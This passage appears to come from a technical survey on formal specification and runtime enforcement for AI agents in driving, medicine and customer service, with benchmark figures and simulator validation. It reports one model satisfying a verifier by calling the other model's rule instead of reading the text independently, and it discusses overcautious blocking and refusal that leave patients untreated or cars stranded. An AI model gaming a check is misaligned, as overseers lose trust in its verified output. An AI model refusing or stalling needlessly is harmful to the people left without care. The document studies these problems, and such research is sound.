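Strict ranking has the same problem as requiring zero hypoglycaemia. If "always at least 70" outranks "keep glucose below 180", the agent has a strong reason to withhold insulin, just as a car that ranks avoiding collisions above all else has a strong reason to stay parked. The top rule therefore has to allow some time below 70, such as the diabetes association's percentage. Someone still has to choose that percentage, and a rulebook only makes the choice visible.

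### A formula for a safe distance

Traffic law often asks drivers to keep a "sufficient" distance, an example that Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) discuss in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*. Software needs a number. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed one in 2017, in a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It assumes the worst behaviour that is still reasonable. The car in front brakes as hard as b_max. The car behind, during its response time ρ, is still accelerating at up to a, and only then brakes, at b_min or harder. With speeds v_r for the rear car and v_f for the front car, the minimum gap is

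d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The terms with ρ outside the brackets give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The fraction with b_min is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last term is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The minimum gap d_min is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. Under the rule "always keep at least d_min", a car following at 35 metres has a margin of about −5 metres.

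That rule is unfair to a careful driver, because another car can cut in and instantly shrink the gap. Mobileye's model therefore separates a dangerous situation from responsibility for it. When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. Like the bus rule, this one has a trigger and then a duty that lasts until some condition ends.

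Manas and colleagues report that researchers have formalized safe-distance rules in a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Such a proof verifies the algebra, but people supply the values, and the proof can be correct even when those values are wrong. If a developer assumes that the rear car can always brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap falls from 40 metres to 22, but on ice the car may not be able to brake at either rate.

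### Whether the formula says what was meant

Experts wrote the formulas above by hand. Hospitals and regulators have thousands of pages of rules in ordinary language, so developers would like language models to translate them into formulas. The main danger is a valid formula with the wrong meaning, because it will pass every syntax check.

The best-known evidence concerns a planning language called PDDL. A PDDL file lists a problem's objects, starting state and goal, and planning software then finds the steps. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could write such files from English descriptions of stacking blocks, moving balls and painting tiles. Each file was compared with a correct one by converting both to graphs, adding any goal facts left implicit, and checking whether renaming objects made the graphs identical. Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1%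 were valid and planning software could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the intended problem. Some failures were due to superfluous type labels rather than misunderstandings.

Those figures are out of date, but people still cite them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., August 2026), a survey, uses a range of 24.8% to 34.2% from this benchmark as evidence that specification is the bottleneck. A month later, *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos et al., 2026) reported results for two newer models on about 60 problems of the same kind, and both were right on the first attempt more than 90% of the time. Schön and colleagues tested even newer models on temporal logic, using a program that decides whether two formulas are equivalent.

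| What the models translated | OpenAI model | Anthropic model |
|---|---|---|
| About 60 Planetarium problems (Rosa and colleagues) | GPT-5.5: 93.2% | Claude Opus 4.7: 96.7% |
| 678 instructions to a mobile robot (Schön and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra: 88.5% | Claude Opus 5.5: 91.0% |
| 1,992 abstract sentences with nested rules | GPT-6 Astra: 73.3% | Claude Opus 5.5: 74.0% |
| 599 commands to a mine rover | GPT-6 Astra: 96.2% | Claude Opus 5.5: 97.2% |

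Schön and colleagues ran each model once and used a low effort setting for GPT-6 Astra, so higher scores are probably possible. The nested row matters most for safety. A nested rule puts one temporal condition inside another. For example, a robot that reaches one place must then avoid a second until it reaches a third. The bus rule has the same form. An error rate of one in four on such rules would be unacceptable without further checks.

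Rules with quantities, such as doses and distances, are harder to assess. On planning problems with durations and numbers, Rosa and colleagues found that only 7% to 25% of the files written by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 matched the reference, although nearly all passed the automatic checks. A file matches only if its encoding is identical apart from object names, so a correct file can fail to match. The true share of correct files is therefore somewhere in a very wide range.

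### How translations go wrong

A formula can be too weak, permitting something the author meant to forbid, or too strong, forbidding something harmless. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both errors with a program that must return the first position of a number in a sorted list. A specification that accepts any position holding the number is too weak, and one that rejects lists with repeated numbers is too strong. Across 581 programming problems, the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a faithful specification for 77.8%, and the other leading models did so for 51% to 58%. Models often failed to write faithful specifications for problems they could solve in code.

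Formulas are often too weak because they express only half of a rule. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), recent models handled most requirements well but had persistent trouble with one that allowed only the person who started a call to talk and everyone else only to listen. The formulas often covered the speaker and omitted the listeners, or the reverse. A bus rule has the same defect if it requires the bus to stop but not to stay stopped.

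Models may also write a formula for a statement that the available vocabulary cannot express. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 informal goals for testing video games, half of which could not be translated into PDDL. Six models from 2025 gave the right response to 92–96% of the 90 goals, but each still wrote a formula for two to four of the 45 untranslatable ones. A reader who saw only the formula would have no reason to doubt it.

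People also make mistakes when writing formal rules. In the published rule list for ScenicRules, the violation score for time to collision with another vehicle uses an acceleration formula, apparently copied from the entry above it.

### Two readings of the same clinical text

The programming benchmarks have test cases that expose a wrong formula, but clinical documents usually don't. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested an alternative on 96 documents that state who may join a clinical trial. One model turned the numerical criteria into a formal rule, for example that age is at least 18 and body mass index is below 35. Another model read the same text and wrote a program that decides eligibility. A verifier called Dafny then checked whether the program and the rule give the same answer for every possible patient.

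When GPT-4.1-mini played both roles, the two readings agreed in 54 of the 91 documents that could be evaluated (59.3%). The strongest pairing, GPT-5.6-luna with GPT-5.4-mini, agreed in 34.4%, and in 42.7% the two readings contradicted each other. In one document, one reading required patients to be 18 or over and the other required them to be under 18. In another, one reading required patients to be over 18 and the other required them to be 18 or over, so the two differed on whether a patient who is exactly 18 qualifies.

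Results from an earlier version of the experiment looked far better, with 50 of 52 documents verified at the first attempt. Both models had received the same list of facts, already extracted from the text, so they could not disagree about what the text said. The verifier was right each time, but its approval was no evidence that the text had been read correctly.

Some of the disagreement follows from the instructions, because Maji told one model to read literally and the other to infer what the trial's authors intended. This may also partly explain why the stronger pair did worse. There was no reference answer, so nobody knows which reading was right, and the low agreement rates are not error rates. The models also had only one attempt each. On the other hand, the task left out every criterion without a number, such as informed consent, which are usually harder to formalize.

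Agreement by number of constraints is more informative than the averages. In the GPT-4.1-mini control, agreement was 78.6% for documents with one to three constraints, 52.8% for four to seven and 15.4% for eight or more. If the shortest group averages two constraints, the readings disagree on roughly 11% of constraints. At that rate, agreement would be about 52% at five or six constraints, very close to what Maji found. It would be about 30% at ten. The observed 15.4% is only two documents out of 13, so chance could explain the difference. At 20 constraints, which a hospital protocol can easily have, fewer than one document in ten would have no disagreement.

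### Catching a wrong rule

The most direct remedy is to ask the rule's author what it means. Dantas and colleagues cite a result in which a clarification dialogue raised accuracy in temporal logic from 44.4% to 86.11%. Those percentages would fit a test with only 36 items, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Asking is still useful because many errors come from sentences with two reasonable readings, and skill at logic cannot settle which one the author meant. For the bus, the useful question is whether the car may go once the lights are off, or only once the stop arm has folded in as well.

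Independent double formalization, as in Maji's study, shows reviewers where to look, but its value depends on the two versions being independent. One model in the study satisfied the verifier by calling the other model's rule, and only a separate audit of the code caught this. Even without such a shortcut, two versions can share a mistake. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) wrote program specifications in two forms, one declarative and one that a computer can run, and proved that the forms agreed. Expert reviewers still found the same misunderstanding in both forms in 9 of 300 cases.

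Mutation tests deliberately alter a rule, such as by changing 70 to 60 or "at least" to "at most", and check that the verifier detects the change. In the GPT-4.1-mini control, all 54 agreed rules passed. In another pairing, the tests exposed a rule that no patient could satisfy, although both models had agreed on it. Passing shows that a rule distinguishes between patients, but not that it does so correctly, so a rule that admits only children to an adult trial would pass.

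Running a specification on concrete cases tests its meaning. Agarwal and colleagues ran each specification on ordinary examples and on tricky inputs that programmers had devised to break each other's solutions. The tricky inputs exposed errors that the ordinary ones missed. A language model judge missed 26% of the failures that this method caught. For driving and medicine, the equivalent is a set of traces like those of the four cars above.

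Such traces also make expert review easier. Halder and colleagues mention user studies that cast doubt on whether people can interpret signal temporal logic at all, and a lawyer or a diabetes nurse is unlikely to spot a misplaced "until". Either could tell within seconds whether car C broke the law. Manas and colleagues describe a project that translates traffic law through structured English into charts, partly so that legal experts can check it. Expert review is slow, but the AUXSPEC results suggest it is worth the time. Experts found errors in 21 (7%) of 300 specifications that had already passed both the test cases and the AI judges, which would be a high error rate for rules that govern insulin doses.

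### What logic cannot supply

Every formula is built from basic statements whose truth has to be determined separately. In the mathematics, a "labelling function" lists which of these statements are true in each state of the world. Textbooks can take this function as given, but an engineer has to build it from cameras or medical records, and no theorem guarantees that it is correct.

The pedestrian rule in ScenicRules requires that the car's outline never overlap that of any person on a list. A simulator supplies a perfect list, but on a street a neural network compiles it from sensor data and can miss a child. The car can then hit the child while its log records full compliance, because the rule covers only people on the list and is always satisfied when the list is empty. The bus rule fails in the same way when the camera misses the flashing lights, since the duty to wait never begins.

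"Urgent" is harder to formalize, because there is no object to detect. The developer has to replace the word with something a record contains, perhaps the triage code a nurse entered, a systolic blood pressure below 90, or the word itself in a referral letter. Each choice selects a different group of patients, and all three miss patients whose symptoms nobody has written down. The formula will be equally precise whichever one the developer picks. A model that has no suitable field may invent a substitute, as Balyo's models did for a few of the impossible goals.

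Even a numerical glucose reading can differ from the patient's true blood glucose. If a sensor can read up to 10% too high, the true value may be 65 when the reading is 72. The developer can use the numerical margin to allow for this error by requiring readings of at least 77, which keeps the true value at 70 or above as long as the 10% figure holds. The drawback is that the agent gives less insulin and leaves the patient's glucose higher.

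## Enforcing written rules while an agent acts

In runtime enforcement, a separate checker tests each action the agent proposes against formal rules before the agent takes it. The checker then allows the action, blocks it, replaces it or passes it to a person.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 180 mg/dL, one unit of insulin lowers it by about 50, and the agent proposes three units. The checker calculates that glucose would fall to 30, below the minimum of 70. It can block the dose, which leaves the patient at 180. It can replace the dose with two units, which should bring the patient to 80. Or it can ask a nurse. If the agent had proposed two units, the checker would have allowed the dose.

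The check depends on an accurate estimate of what the action will do. If each unit of insulin actually lowers this patient's glucose by 65 mg/dL, two units will bring it from 180 to 50, and the log will still show that the dose passed the check.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers used the Simplex architecture long before language models existed. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine most of the time. A switch gives control to a much simpler controller when the complex one is about to make the machine unsafe. This design is attractive because engineers have to verify only the simple controller and the switch.

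The switch has to hand over control while the simple controller can still prevent a crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the simple controller can only brake, at 4 m/s². It needs 50 metres to stop. If the switch checks the road ten times a second, the car covers two metres between checks, so the switch has to act while a stationary obstacle is still at least 52 metres away. At 45 metres it is too late for the simple controller, even though the complex one might have steered around the obstacle. The simple controller's limits therefore determine how cautious the whole car is. Engineers can add abilities such as steering to the simple controller, but this makes it harder to verify.

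Bombarda and colleagues built a safety controller for an AI driving agent on a simulated highway. The controller monitors the traffic and the agent's chosen action, and replaces the action if it could lead to a collision. They wrote the replacement strategies as an abstract state machine, a formal model that a computer can run, so they could verify the strategies separately from the driving agent.

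### Rules attached to single actions

Agents built on language models act mostly by calling software tools, and the possible calls are much more varied than the things a car can do. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing rules for such agents. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, which can be to stop, ask the user, carry out a preset action, or make the model reconsider.

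One AgentSpec rule stops a household robot when it is about to pour something onto an object that is not on a list of things that may get wet. This rule alone dealt with 96 of the 250 dangerous tasks in the test. The robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category, such as those that involve dropping things, without AgentSpec and none with it. Its success on harmless tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

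The driving tests used Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in eight scenarios where it had broken a traffic law or failed to finish its journey. In one it entered a junction on a red light, and in another it drove faster than 30 km/h in fog or rain. With handwritten rules, Apollo complied in all eight. This shows that the language can express the rules that were needed, but not how a car would do in other scenarios, because the rules came from an earlier project that had repaired these same eight. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they worked in five of the eight.

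Evaluating a condition took one to three milliseconds on the robot and on a coding agent, which would be fast enough for a car. Asking a person takes far longer, and many of the questions are unnecessary. In the coding tests, AgentSpec flagged 333 programs, and Wang and colleagues judged 58 of them harmless. All the flagged programs came from requests designed to be risky. In ordinary use, where few requests are dangerous, the share of false alarms would probably be much higher, and people who see mostly false alarms tend to start approving everything.

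### Safe success rate

An agent can score well on conformance, the share of tasks without a violation, by refusing every task, and can score well on the number of tasks completed by breaking rules. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) argue in *AgentLTL* that in safety-critical work, whether a result is correct depends partly on the procedure used to reach it, so they score agents' records against temporal-logic rules.

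The safe success rate is the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. If an agent completes 70 tasks out of 100 and breaks a rule in 15 of those 70, its safe success rate is 55%. Researchers also call this rate "utility" or "success", among other names, but the studies that follow all calculate it the same way.

### Generating a compliant action

Many rules concern the order of actions, such as checking who a customer is before opening that customer's order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system for enforcing such rules. Agent-C records every tool call. As the model writes the next call, a logic solver checks whether the sequence including that call could still end up following the rules.

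If it could not, Agent-C discards the offending words, makes the model less likely to choose them again, and has it continue from there. Developers lack the access to commercial models that this requires, so with those models Agent-C requests a whole new call. If every attempt fails, it issues a harmless error message. The model usually ends up with a permitted next step instead of a refusal. In customer service, that step often helps with the task too, since an agent that has to identify the customer first would have needed to do so anyway.

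Kamath and colleagues proved that no call that breaks an encoded rule can get through. The proof assumes that nothing else changes the underlying data while the agent is working, which is reasonable for a shop's database but not for a street, where other road users keep moving. Enforcement also raised the average task time with one mid-sized model from 333 to 480 seconds. That delay is a minor nuisance in a shop, but a driving decision can't wait that long.

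The team tested Agent-C on simulated customers of an online shop and an airline. GPT-5's conformance rose from 83.7% to 100%, as the proof predicts. Its safe success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The conformance figures pool 165 ordinary requests with 34 in which the customer tries to get around the policy. On the ordinary requests alone, safe success rose from 71.0% to 73.6% in the shop and from 38.0% to 42.8% at the airline. That is about three more requests out of 115 and two out of 50, so the gain could be due to chance, but enforcement evidently did not hurt GPT-5's performance much. For the small open model Qwen3-8B, safe success in the shop rose from 11.3% to 42.1%, a gain far too large to be due to chance.

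### Checking a plan before acting

Agent-C checks one call at a time, so an agent can obey every rule and still reach a point where no permitted action completes the task. To avoid this, *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the model first write a whole plan as a chart of steps and branches. A program verifier then checks that every path obeys the rules and that none gets stuck. Suppose a plan for cancelling a flight includes looking up the booking and checking its age, but omits the required check that the customer hasn't already flown. The verifier rejects the plan before the agent takes any action, and the model repairs it.

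The agent may still deviate from the plan, so a monitor also checks each call and blocks any that would break a rule. After a block, the agent can consult the plan to see which steps remain. Soteria can also enforce rules that require a later action. Blocking alone can stop an agent from overwriting a file it has not read, but it cannot make the agent read the file back afterwards. Medicine has many rules that require a follow-up action, such as measuring glucose again after treating low blood glucose.

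He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks. With the full system, every run obeyed all the rules, and safe success was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. Safe success reached 88.0% on airline tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. Both parts of the system mattered. With verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still broke a rule in one in five airline tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash in two in five.

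The results were much worse on 43 longer tasks involving files and documents, where safe success was between 9.3% and 18.6%. The best model followed every rule but still left about four out of five tasks undone. Soteria also cost more on the customer-service tasks. With Opus 4.6, for example, an airline task cost 80 cents instead of 32 cents. People had to check and correct the formal rules, which took a few hours for each of the three areas, and the guarantee covers only what those rules express.

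### The Verifier Tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, March 2026) reported a much less encouraging result. The study tested two open models on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, allowing GPT-OSS-20B up to 15 conversation turns and GLM-4-9B up to 30. Each model worked with no checker, with a general checker, and with a checker that also had the company's policy, for 2,970 runs in all.

The checkers caught up to 94.1% of the proposals that broke a rule, but safe success was below 5% in every setting except one, where it was 5.3%. The agents often failed to recover after a proposal was blocked, and most of the tasks they completed involved a violation. The checkers also multiplied the amount of text the models processed by 2.0 to 2.8.

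The study shows that catching violations did not turn them into safe completions. Despite what the name suggests, enforcement could not have reduced safe success by much, because the safe success rate without a checker was already between 0% and 2.6%.

| Study and enforcement method | Agent | Airline safe success | Retail safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues, checker with policy | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
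| Same | GLM-4-9B | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.6% → 2.9% |
| Kamath and colleagues, Agent-C | Qwen3-8B | 12.0% → 39.3% | 11.3% → 42.1% |
| Same | GPT-5 | 38.0% → 42.8% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| He and colleagues, AgentSpec | Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% → 56.0% | 46.5% → 37.7% |
| Same team, Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% |

Each arrow runs from no enforcement to enforcement. He and colleagues used a later version of the benchmark, so changes within a row are more meaningful than differences between teams.

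Neither model size nor conversation length explains why Agent-C did so much better. Qwen3-8B is smaller than both models that Sah and colleagues tested. When they raised GPT-OSS-20B's limit on retail tasks from 15 turns to 30, its overall success rose from 3.2% to 5.2%, and longer limits did not raise it further.

The most obvious difference is that Agent-C uses a logic solver as its checker, while Sah and colleagues used the same small language model that acted as the agent, with different instructions. Their checker could make mistakes. When it rejected an action, it returned a criticism, and the agent had to find a better action. After three rejections the last proposal went ahead anyway, though this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a checker.

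Some of the gap is unrelated to enforcement. Even without a checker, Qwen3-8B had a safe success rate of 11–12% in Agent-C's tests, while the larger GPT-OSS-20B had no safe successes in the study by Sah and colleagues. Their separate audit also treated any use of details the agent had not obtained from the records as a violation, and this type of violation alone appeared in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. They also simulated customers with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, whereas Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may have given clearer answers.

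Nobody has yet run both checkers on the same agent with the same scoring, and Dantas and colleagues caution that the Verifier Tax result comes from a single study. The closest thing to a replication is He and colleagues' test of AgentSpec, which blocks actions but offers no plan. AgentSpec lowered safe success for all four models on retail tasks but raised it for three of them on airline tasks. Blocking alone seems to have a modest and unpredictable effect on safe success, and a system that also supplies a workable next step does much better.

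### Checking medical decisions against guidelines

Records show whether an agent identified a customer, but it may take days to learn whether a diagnosis is right. In *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate the probability that a diagnosis is correct. At each step, such as taking a history or ordering a scan, a language model rates how well the agent's action fits the relevant clinical guidelines. The method converts each rating p into log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and adds them up, giving later steps more weight.

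Without that weighting, ratings of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9 become 1.39, −0.41 and 2.20, which add up to 3.18. The low rating for the second step reduces the total but does not determine it. A small statistical model, fitted to cases with known diagnoses, then converts the total into a probability. If the result is too uncertain, the system consults more guidelines and compares the diagnosis with the main alternatives.

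The team tested this on three diseases using hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database. The checker scored a correct diagnosis higher than an incorrect one with a probability above 0.94. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was below 0.10. For comparison, a checker that gave every diagnosis a 55.6% chance of being correct would have a Brier score of 0.25 if 55.6% of them were correct. When the agent produced several diagnoses and the checker chose among them, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 77.5%.

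More than one diagnosis in five was still wrong, so it is better to follow the researchers' proposal and withhold doubtful diagnoses or refer them to a doctor. The hospital can choose the threshold. The probabilities carry no formal guarantee for any single case, and they are reliable only for patients like those in the fitting data, so they would need to be checked again for a new disease or hospital.

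*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) describes MedDEx, a system that uses ordinary program code instead of a language model to apply a medical guideline. The model reads the patient's record and fills in a fixed set of values, the code uses them to determine which treatments the guideline permits, and the model then writes the plan. On a benchmark of guideline decisions, MedDEx raised the share of correct conclusions with Qwen3-8B from 83.2% to 96.3%. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the share rose only from 68.8% to 69.7%, partly because the guideline often left several options open. MedDEx needed two model calls per case, while one system of cooperating agents needed about 21.

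For lung cancer, the code computes the stage from facts that the model extracts, such as the tumour's size and how far the cancer has spread. The stage was exactly right in 18–32% of cases, depending on the language and the model. This was better than nearly all the alternatives, but the guideline code still started from the wrong stage in most cases. The models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones would probably read the records better.

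VerClin, which Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*, handles missing facts more carefully. Its logic can treat a condition as supported, contradicted, both or unknown. In the paper's example, a man with chest tightness and a sore calf has recently taken a 13-hour flight. His first heart test is normal, but that does not contradict the flight or the sore calf, so guidance about blood clots still applies. VerClin also ranks guidance by both the seriousness of the risk and the strength of the evidence, so a critical warning with weak evidence comes before low-priority advice with strong evidence.

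VerClin scored 50.4 on the difficult version of HealthBench, a set of health conversations that graders mark against detailed criteria. The same underlying model with a simple text search of the guidelines scored 45.7. On the version for professionals, the scores were 74.4 and 69.9, and on a third benchmark the two systems tied. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they refined VerClin using failures on the same benchmarks, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

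VerClin gives the final model the guidance and an instruction to include it, but no program checks whether the answer includes it. A developer who needed enforcement would have to add that check, which would be harder than checking a tool call because the answer is free text.

### When refusing does harm

Blocking an action is usually safe for a shop or an airline, because an order that nobody changes stays as it was. But a patient's condition or the traffic around a car can change while the agent does nothing. Two of the eight driving failures in the AgentSpec tests came from doing too little. In one, the car stopped in the fast lane because of an obstacle and did not change lanes. In the other, it got stuck behind a stationary vehicle.

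How hard a car brakes also matters. One rule that o1 wrote made the car stop suddenly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². To avoid a crash, that driver needs a gap of about 28 metres if the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², but only about 6 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s². A checker that braked as hard as possible in every uncertain situation would therefore prevent some frontal collisions but cause some rear-end ones.

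Handing the decision to a person can also take too long. If a remote operator takes five seconds to answer, a car travelling at 72 km/h will have gone 100 metres. The car needs something safe to do in the meantime, such as slowing gently and moving to the shoulder, and the right choice depends on the road. A fleet operator can also keep cars off roads that have no safe place to stop.

In medicine, refusal can leave an illness untreated, as it would have in many of the NOHARM consultations. The danger is clearer with insulin pumps. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, so a pump that stops completely can lead within hours to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. If the glucose sensor fails, a rule that stops insulin when there is no reading removes the risk of an overdose but creates a risk of ketoacidosis. It is safer for the pump to return to the fixed background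 rate set by the patient's doctor, which serves as the trusted simple controller.

The fallback needs its own tests. For an insulin checker, testers have to count the hours above 180 mg/dL as well as those below 70, and record what happened to the patient after each blocked dose.

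## Simulated roads and patients, and how their realism is checked

Developers usually run tests like these in a simulator first, because a faulty fallback can't hurt anyone there. Often they have also trained the agent in the same simulator. How well the results predict the agent's behavior in real use depends on how the simulator was built, and each way of building one has its own typical errors.

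### Simulated roads

The simplest method replays a recorded drive and changes something in it. Engineers can add a pedestrian, move a parked van, or let new software drive the car through the old scene. But the other road users keep to their recorded paths whatever the car does. Suppose that in the recording the car drove past a school bus with another car close behind, and the new software correctly stops for the bus. The recorded follower drives straight through the stopped car, so the simulator logs a collision that a real driver would have avoided by braking. Developers can replace the recorded follower with a model that reacts, but then the result depends on that model. If the model always brakes, an agent can learn that cutting in is always safe.

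A second method builds a three-dimensional copy of the scene from camera images and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The car can then take a different route through the copy. Waymo (2026) points out that such copies break down visually when the new route strays too far from the original one, because the sensors never recorded what is there. For example, if the recording car only followed a school bus, the copy has no front of the bus, so engineers can't use it to test a car coming from the opposite direction.

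Waymo simulates driving with a world model, a neural network that generates the scene as the car drives through it. The company built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large, varied set of videos, then trained it further to produce lidar data as well. Engineers can control the car's driving, change the layout of the road and its users, or use a written prompt to control the whole scene. Waymo's examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and an elephant. The model can also convert dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo considers this its most realistic output because it starts from real footage.

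A world model can fill gaps that a reconstruction cannot, but its additions are guesses. It will generate a front for the bus, and nothing guarantees that the stop arm will stay out for as long as the lights flash. Lidar is a particular worry because ordinary videos contain no lidar data. Waymo promotes the model's ability to simulate situations its fleet has never met, but it has no recordings of those situations to check the simulations against. Waymo also says that quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations, although a more efficient version of the model helps. Waiting for a bus can take several minutes in which very little should change, so any drift in the picture could matter.

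### Simulated patients

Google trained AMIE, its research system for diagnostic interviews, partly on simulated consultations. Patients played by language models are too cooperative, and they can also make things up. If an agent in training asks about a symptom that the case file leaves out, the model may invent a plausible answer that points to a different disease, and training then penalizes the agent for following that evidence.

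For insulin, developers use equations that describe the body. The best-studied set is the UVA/Padova simulator, from the Universities of Virginia and Padova, which has been through more comparison with real patients than most simulators in this field. In Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, the core is a pair of equations for two pools of glucose:

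dGp/dt = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k1·Gp + k2·Gt

dGt/dt = −Uid + k1·Gp − k2·Gt

Gp is the glucose in the blood and in tissues that exchange with it quickly, and Gt is the glucose in slower tissues such as muscle. EGP is the glucose the liver releases, and Ra is the glucose that arrives from a meal. The brain and red blood cells use glucose at a constant rate, Uii, and the kidneys remove some (E) when the level is high. Uid is the glucose use that depends on insulin. The terms with k1 and k2 move glucose between the pools.

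The glucose concentration in the blood is Gp divided by a volume. Suppose that volume is 2 decilitres per kilogram of body weight, and glucose leaves the blood 2 milligrams per kilogram per minute faster than it enters. The concentration then falls by 1 mg/dL each minute, so a patient at 110 mg/dL reaches 70 mg/dL in 40 minutes.

Insulin lowers EGP and raises Uid, both after a delay. Other equations describe how insulin moves from under the skin, where the pump delivers it, to the blood, and how food moves through the stomach and gut. These delays make dosing difficult, because an agent may already have given enough insulin to correct a high reading. According to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*, the model has 13 differential equations, and 36 parameters describe each virtual patient.

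The 300 virtual patients include 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The developers created each one by drawing a random set of parameter values from a distribution that describes how the values vary together. For the first version, released in 2008, reliable distributions existed only for adults without diabetes. Dalla Man and colleagues explain that the team kept the variation between people and shifted the averages, for example by raising the liver's glucose production. The team then shifted the adult averages again to get children and adolescents.

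The 2013 version brought stricter rules for discarding implausible simulated patients. One rule removes any patient whose combination of values is more unusual than the 95th percentile. This removes physiologically implausible patients, but it also excludes unusual patients like those clinics treat, whom an insulin agent is probably most likely to harm.

### Acceptance in place of animal trials

In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of automatic insulin controllers. In April the FDA cleared a human trial on simulated evidence alone. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) argues that several hundred varied virtual patients test a controller's limits better than a small number of animals. The simulated glucose sensor also had pessimistic errors.

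The FDA accepted both the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator for single-meal scenarios only, according to Dalla Man and colleagues. They write that results over several meals would be unrealistic because the parameters stay fixed all day. Kovatchev and colleagues call simulation a prerequisite to clinical trials, not a substitute for them, and warn that good simulated performance does not guarantee good performance in people.

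In the first human trials, patients had less night-time hypoglycaemia with controllers developed this way than with ordinary pump treatment. But Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) acknowledge in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* that real patients had hypoglycaemia far more often than virtual ones. A likely reason is that the 2008 equations left out the increase in insulin's effect as glucose falls below a certain level. The 2013 version makes insulin act more strongly once glucose drops below the patient's usual level, with the effect levelling off at 60 mg/dL. It also adds glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose.

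### How the predictions compared with patients

*In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (Visentin, 2016) compared both versions with data from 24 adults with type 1 diabetes. Each adult ate a dinner and a breakfast on two occasions, which gave 96 glucose traces. Visentin gave the 100 virtual adults the same meals and insulin and, for each real trace, picked the virtual adult whose glucose fitted it best.

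| Measure after meals | Real patients | 2008 simulator | 2013 simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 156.9 | 155.9 | 157.3 |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 33.9% | 32.7% | 33.4% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Hypoglycaemic events | 37 | 19 | 32 |

The 2008 simulator got the average right to within 1 mg/dL and missed about half of the hypoglycaemic events. Anyone who had checked only the average, or only the high readings, would have called it excellent. The diabetes association's limit is 4% of the time below 70, so a treatment could have passed comfortably in the simulator and been borderline in people. (The traces cover only the hours after two meals, so the comparison with a whole-day limit is loose.)

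The 2013 version reproduces low-glucose events much more accurately but overstates how long patients' glucose stays low. For screening, overstating this time is better than understating it, because fewer dangerous controllers get through, although some good ones are rejected. It is less clearly good for training, since an agent that practises on patients whose glucose stays low for too long may learn to give too little insulin.

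Choosing the best of 100 virtual adults after seeing the real trace makes a close fit much easier. The good result for the 2013 version therefore shows that the simulator can produce such a trace, but is weak evidence that it would have predicted one. The bad result for the 2008 version is more convincing, because that version missed the events even with 100 attempts at each trace. The matched virtual adults also differed from their real counterparts. Their ratio of carbohydrate to insulin, which sets a patient's mealtime dose, differed by 67% on average, although Visentin attributes part of this to real patients whose own ratios were poorly chosen. No single virtual adult matched both the dinner and the breakfast of the same person.

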